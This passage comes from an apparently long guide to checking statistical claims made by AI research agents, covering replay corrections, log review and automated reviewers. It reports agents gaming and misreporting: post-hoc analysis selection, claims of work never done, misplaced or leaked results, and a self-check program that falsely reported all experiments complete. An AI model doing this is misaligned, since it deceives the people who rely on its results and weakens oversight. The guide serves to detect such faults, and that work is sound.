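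Exact corrections can also raise a p-value sharply. Suppose an analyst runs 20 independent tests and reports the smallest p-value, 0.001. Sood shows that one standard method divides this value by the second-smallest. If the second-smallest is 0.002, the corrected p-value is 0.5, and if it is 0.2, the corrected p-value is 0.005. The replay formula averages over the results the other tests might have given, so in principle it would give about 0.02 in both cases.

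Rerunning an unknown selection procedure is an older idea too. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) describes a method that reruns an algorithm on slightly altered data, and *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022) uses resampled data instead. Both methods assume that the algorithm's output depends on only a few summary numbers, which is unrealistic for an agent that can read any cell in any file. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) drops that assumption but needs simulated datasets in which the null hypothesis is true, and a null hypothesis about employment doesn't specify what wages, prices and opening hours should look like in those datasets.

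Replay avoids both requirements by correcting only one p-value. It does not correct the estimate of 2.97 workers, which may be too large for the same reason that the p-value is too small. A corrected interval for the effect is possible in principle but would take more computation.

The New Jersey correction required rerunning the agent 3,000 times, and the immigration correction required 1,000 reruns. At the price per run that Miao and colleagues paid for their 60 runs, 3,000 would cost around $5,000. That may be reasonable for a claim that will influence a law, but not for every result an agent produces.

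A checker can sometimes stop much earlier, because the multiplier can never exceed 1 divided by the overall rate at which the agent picks the analysis. If the agent picks it in about 90 percent of a few dozen replays on unsorted subsamples, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, a p-value of 0.041 cannot rise above roughly 0.046.

### When the correction fails

The method assumes that the data consist of independent units. A checker can keep related records together, as the researchers did with respondents from the same country, but the proofs don't cover time series or regions that influence their neighbours. The assumption is questionable even in the New Jersey example, where the method treats the 410 restaurants as independent. Anything that affected all restaurants in one state would make the original p-value too small, and the correction would start from that wrong value.

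The multiplier must also be about the same in the subsamples as in the full data, or at least no smaller. This is the hardest assumption to check. An effect that is 2 standard errors from zero in the full data is only about 0.6 standard errors from zero in a tenth of the data. If such an effect influences which analysis the agent chooses, the replays may not reveal it, and running more of them will not help. A mathematical bound limits how much the original choice can distort the subsamples, but it is loose at realistic sizes. For an analysis that the agent would choose 10 percent of the time, the bound allows the selection rates to be off by up to 34 percentage points when the subsamples are a tenth of the data, and by up to 65 points when they contain 150 of the 410 restaurants. These are worst cases over all possible agents, so the simulations are a better guide to typical performance.

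The immigration result deserves extra caution because standard errors based on 16 countries are often too small. The full dataset had only 46 countries, so the subsamples had to be about a third of the data.

The correction also works only if the agent repeats its original choice often enough in the replays. In the simulated trial with no effect, 19 of the 99 analyses did not reappear in any of their 640 replays, and the test treated them as not significant. This will happen more often with vaguer prompts. A prompt that names the outcome and the population makes the correction more precise and reduces the compute it needs.

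Replay also depends on the agent's honesty, since each agent describes its own analysis and usually judges the match. If agents overlook matches equally often in both groups, the errors cancel, because only the ratio of a1 to a0 matters. False matches are more harmful. With the selection rates from the simulated trial, a reported p-value of 0.003 is corrected to 0.089, but if agents also declared a false match in one percent of replays in each group, the corrected value would be 0.025 and look significant. For the New Jersey data, the researchers had GPT-6.1-Sol judge the matches made by GPT-6-Luna, and a checker should do something similar whenever matches are rare.

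The comparison does not account for how the agent calculated its standard errors. It would therefore not correct for an agent that keeps the same model but switches to a formula that gives smaller standard errors. Gunsilius and colleagues leave that problem for later work.

The correction also assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. If an economist reads the first report, asks the agent to try teenagers instead, and keeps the second report, the economist has done part of the selection. Rerunning the agent on the second prompt would not reproduce that part. A checker needs the full history of prompts, and if anyone wrote a prompt in response to earlier results, the corrected p-value is probably still too low.

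Replay, like a holdout, does not correct for confounding, because every subsample has the same confounders as the full data. A strong confounder can even make a result look more trustworthy. If it produces a clear association in nearly every subsample, the agent is unlikely to switch to another analysis, so the two selection rates will be almost equal and the p-value will hardly change.

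## Reviewing the report, the code and the logs

Replaying an agent thousands of times costs too much for most claims, so a checker usually has to judge a result from what a single run left behind: a report, a saved script with its data, and a log. Some faults are visible in the report, but many are not. In this table, each column assumes the reviewer also has everything to its left:

| Fault | Report | Data and code | Full log |
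|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion that contradicts its own p-value | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Misread column or reversed sign | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Number copied from the wrong analysis | Hidden | Often visible | Visible |
| Analyses that the agent tried and dropped | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly visible |
| Earlier runs with other prompts | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, unless the checker gets the log of every run |

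An unmeasured confounder is missing from the table because no file contains it.

### How much the log helps

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in two older systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule classifies strings of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers before.

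- **Choosing easy tests.** The AI Scientist v2 could pick from 20 datasets. When it saw the best previous score on each, 47 percent of its picks came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 percent when it did not. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.
- **Data leakage.** Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97 to 100 percent in four runs where deliberately wrong labels should have capped the score at 70 or 80 percent. It had made its own data or used only part of the data provided, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.
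- **Misusing metrics.** The systems did not seem to pick whichever measure flattered them. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first.
- **Post-hoc selection.** Each system chose the best of five finished projects. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the project with the best training results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the project with the weakest training results, but now chose it 49 percent of the time.

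Post-hoc selection is the closest of the four to p-hacking, because the system uses the test results to decide what to report.

The researchers then tested whether a reviewer could find these faults. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare, so they planted examples by editing the code and logs. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that is now very old:

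| Percent flagged | Faulty projects, paper alone | Faulty projects, with code and logs | Sound projects, paper alone | Sound projects, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy tests | 67 | 87 | 52 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 83 | 56 | 22 |
| Misusing metrics | 42 | 76 | 44 | 29 |
| Post-hoc selection | 32 | 67 | 25 | 27 |
| Average | 47 | 78 | 44 | 30 |

With only the paper, the reviewer flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones. With the code and logs as well, it caught twice as many cases of post-hoc selection and raised hardly any more false alarms. Luo and colleagues did not test code and logs separately, but they think the reviewer found leakage mainly through the code and selection through the logs. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A newer model would probably do better in both conditions, but with only the paper, it still could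 not find a discarded analysis that the paper never mentions.

A reader who knows the question very well can sometimes suspect selection from the paper alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the topics of two machine-learning papers, and the researchers who had written those papers reviewed and rejected both attempts. One reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". But the agents' papers were also badly written and poorly motivated, and a checker can rarely find a reviewer who has just done the same study.

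### Why a selected analysis can pass

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 160 reports from agents with opposing beliefs. For each analysis, they gave it a summary of the outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and standard errors, with about as much detail as a typical published paper. Its task was to decide whether any error was serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate. It passed 86 percent of the reports, at similar rates for the two sides.

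People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, three people to each, without knowing that agents had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 reports (78 percent). However, the reviewers often disagreed. Their average score on Gwet's AC1, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.30, where 1 is perfect. This means two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60 percent of the time. The reviewers passed 69 percent of reports on average, and two people passing reports at random at that rate would agree 57 percent of the time. One expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is sound.

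Newer agents' analyses pass review even more often. GPT-6.1-Sol approved 98.5 percent of GPT-6-Luna's New Jersey analyses, and the rate rose to 99.5 percent after Claude Opus 5.5 audited the verdicts. Yet Gunsilius and colleagues found clear signs of selection in the same analyses, including a cluster of reported p-values just below 0.05.

These reviewers checked whether the chosen analysis was valid, and it was. Measuring employment without managers and adjusting for restaurant chain is reasonable for any researcher. The p-value is misleading only because the agent might have reported a different analysis if this one had given a weaker result.

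Suppose two economists report the same specification with the same p-value of 0.03. One registered it in advance, and the other picked it from 20 specifications. Their reports can match word for word, so a reviewer who reads only the reports has to give both the same verdict. If reviewers pass 86 percent of selected analyses and 86 percent of analyses fixed in advance, a pass does not change the odds that an analysis was selected. Review can still remove analyses with obvious errors, but a checker should not treat a pass as evidence that the p-value is correct.

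### Papers that do not match the work

When an agent selects its analysis, every number in the report can still be accurate. Many agents' papers have a more basic fault. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues, a team at Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Nine agents attempted every follow-up, which produced 135 papers with code and logs. A judge running on GPT-6 Astra graded them against conditions the scientists had set. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The problems fell into seven categories, and many papers had more than one:

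| Integrity problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| The paper draws misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the older method it compares itself with | 15 |
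| The code contains typed-in results presented as computed ones | 2 |

A paper failed if it failed a single item. If passing 90 percent of the items had been enough, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21. Results also varied widely by agent. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none.

The verdicts also depend on the judge, which ran on the same model as the best-scoring agent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the pass rate.

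Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked the sources of 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of those, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and the other six were missing from the files. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another gave the older method's result as the new method's.

Searching the output files for a number is a poor test, because it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported results. Suppose, for example, that a report on the New Jersey study describes an analysis of 357 restaurants, adjusted for chain and ownership, and gives an effect of 2.76 workers. That number is in the output, but it comes from the unadjusted comparison. The adjusted analysis gives 2.30, with a p-value above 0.05.

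Agents often miss these errors when they check their own work. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. In one of those runs, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had completed every planned experiment. The program checked only the experiments the agent had later scheduled, not all those in the original plan, so it reported 41 of 41 complete even though four planned experiments had never started. A checker should compare the work with the original plan.

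These papers concern computational science, so their failure rates may not apply to causal claims about policy or disease, though an agent can put a number in the wrong place in any field.

### Reviewers that run the code

The largest test of agents as reviewers comes from a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at about four cents each.

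The journal's text-only referees were cheap but not very useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The referees could not tell whether a draft had disclosed its weakness or hidden it.

Agents did much better when they examined the code. The agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the submission. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent and was no longer significant.

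A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%), and minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%). A checker should therefore ask a reviewing agent for a script that tests each objection, rather than rank objections by how serious they sound.

The agents were worse at judging what results mean. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68 percent presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This matters more for causal claims, because they depend on assumptions that a script can't confirm.

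Reviewing agents can also share the blind spots of the agents they review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that models trained on similar data make correlated errors and rate their own outputs more favourably. A reviewing agent from another company reduces this risk. In the system that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes, a model from a different family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

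### Automated reproduction

A rerun tests whether the saved script produces the reported number. Another model can write a new analysis of the same data to test whether the result depends on the original code.

Holtdirk and colleagues compared a model with human analysts at this second task, using 82 studies that both had reanalyzed. The model reached the original conclusion in 95 percent of the studies, and the analysts did so in 83 percent. The model's effect sizes were close to the original in 40 percent of the studies, compared with 28 percent for the analysts.

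That does not mean the model was more accurate, because the people could choose their own approach, while the model had the paper and instructions to test its claim. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. A model's agreement with a report it has just read is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent analysis. A checker can reduce this problem by giving the second model the data, the estimand and the methods but hiding the estimate and the conclusion.

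When Holtdirk and colleagues asked for supporting evidence in one version of the request and a sceptical test in another, the share of effect sizes close to the original differed by only four percentage points. This fits Alizadeh and colleagues' finding that a slanted request on the immigration question changed an agent's verdicts far more than its estimates.

### An order for the review

A good order puts the cheap, mechanical checks first, so that an expert doesn't spend an afternoon on the design of a study whose main number is wrong:

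| Step | What to do | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun | Run the saved script on the original data, on a clean computer, without the agent | A different number, missing files, or results typed into the code |
| 2. Trace the numbers | Match each number to a line of output, including its outcome, sample and model | The right number from the wrong analysis |
| 3. Count the analyses | Count every result the agent saw before it chose, in every run and for every prompt | A higher count than the report admits |
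| 4. Compare log and report | List what the agent planned, what it ran and what it reported | Dropped outcomes, unexplained exclusions, or work that never ran |
| 5. Judge the design | Ask what would have happened without the cause, and why the comparison reveals it | An assumption that the report never states or defends |

This order has one exception. If a two-minute reading shows a hopeless design, such as a direct comparison of voters with non-voters, the checker can stop there.

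Counting commands or scripts in step 3 can badly understate the search, because one command can loop over six outcomes, four samples and two sets of controls, which makes 48 analyses. With 48 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.001, and even that may be too lenient if the agent chose its tests after seeing results. The count is therefore more useful for deciding what to do next than for correcting the p-value. The checker can accept the p-value if the log contains one analysis that matches a registered plan, but with 48 analyses and no plan, the claim needs a holdout, a replay or new data.

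The harness should produce the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) presents vaibify, a software package that isolates and monitors agents while they write scientific code and analyze its output.

Reading the report last can also help, because a polished story affects how a reviewer sees the evidence. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that journals run the code themselves and give reviewers a summary of the results to read before the authors' account. The authors could improve the code or write a rebuttal but could not edit the summary. A checker can similarly write down what the output supports before reading the agent's conclusion.

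### Where to spend expert time

Agents already produce papers faster than people can read them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites ScientistTwo, a system whose builders generated 86 papers and relied mainly on AI reviewers. Human reviewers read only 33 of the papers.

Screening can help experts choose which reports to check. Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a serious fault and an expert has time to check ten. Ten chosen at random would include two faulty ones on average. At the average rates Luo and colleagues measured for screening with code and logs, a screen would flag about 16 of the faulty reports and 24 of the sound ones, so ten chosen at random from the flagged reports would include about four faulty ones. Screening with the paper alone would be hardly better than choosing at random.

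The screen would also miss about four faulty reports among the 60 it did not flag. The expert should read some of those too, to find out how often the screen misses faults. A random sample of 15 would include at least one of the four about 69 percent of the time. A checker can also plant known faults in a few reports and measure how many the human or model reviewers catch.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a tool that traces reported numbers to result files without using a language model. It looks for each reported value in the files and scores how many words the value's label there shares with the text around the number in the report. It repeats this with slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if the match is good and the reported value scores higher than every altered one.

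People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers the tool certified. But it certified only 23 percent of all results, and most of the others were also correct, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a result, not to assume it is wrong. A model given the same evidence accepted 95 percent of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the tool. Among numbers not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 on which the tool and the model agreed were correct, so people can skip those and check the rest.

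The tool also showed that checking a paper's headline numbers can reveal little about the rest. The official judge usually approved the headline numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, but the tool could certify only 14 percent of all the numbers in them, compared with 76 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the uncertified values were correct but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, while others were not in any file.

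How much review a claim needs depends as much on the consequences of an error as on its probability. A claim that will change a law or a treatment deserves a full review even if it passes every screen, but a lead for further laboratory work may need only the first two steps.

Experts' time is best used to check identification, which programs cannot settle. Experts may also agree with each other more if the checker asks them specific questions instead of whether the analysis is sound. For New Jersey, the checker could ask a labour economist whether anything besides the minimum wage changed for low-wage restaurants there in 1992, and in which direction that would bias the estimate.

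### Who answers for the claim

Some researchers would let agents do most of the reviewing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that a reviewer doesn't need to be human to do any part of the job, and that agent review should be compared with ordinary peer review, which also misses errors. But it grants that human reviewers have two advantages over current agents. Their errors are less correlated with the author's, and they lose reputation if they approve flawed work. An agent has no reputation to lose, although people can measure its track record.

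*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that AI systems should not make the final decision for now. Peer review works partly by averaging diverse judgments, and current models tend to make the same judgments. This argument could weaken if models become more varied or if audits show that their errors are independent. Accountability is the stronger reason to keep a person in charge. If a legislature acts on a false claim, someone has to explain the decision, correct the record and bear the consequences, even if the system's error rate has been measured.

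People can also trust agents too little. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* suggests that withholding accurate work out of distrust is arguably worse than trusting unvalidated work. That may be true of a simulation that others can easily repeat, but it is less convincing for a claim about a drug or a minimum wage, where a mistake may harm people before anyone finds it.

Whoever publishes or acts on the claim should sign a short statement of what they checked themselves, what a program or model checked, and what nobody checked. The statement might read, "I reran the script and got the same estimate. A model traced the numbers in the tables. The log contains 48 analyses, and no plan existed beforehand. Nobody has assessed the parallel-trends assumption." Because nobody has assessed that assumption, the report can describe a difference between two states but should not attribute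 it to the minimum wage.
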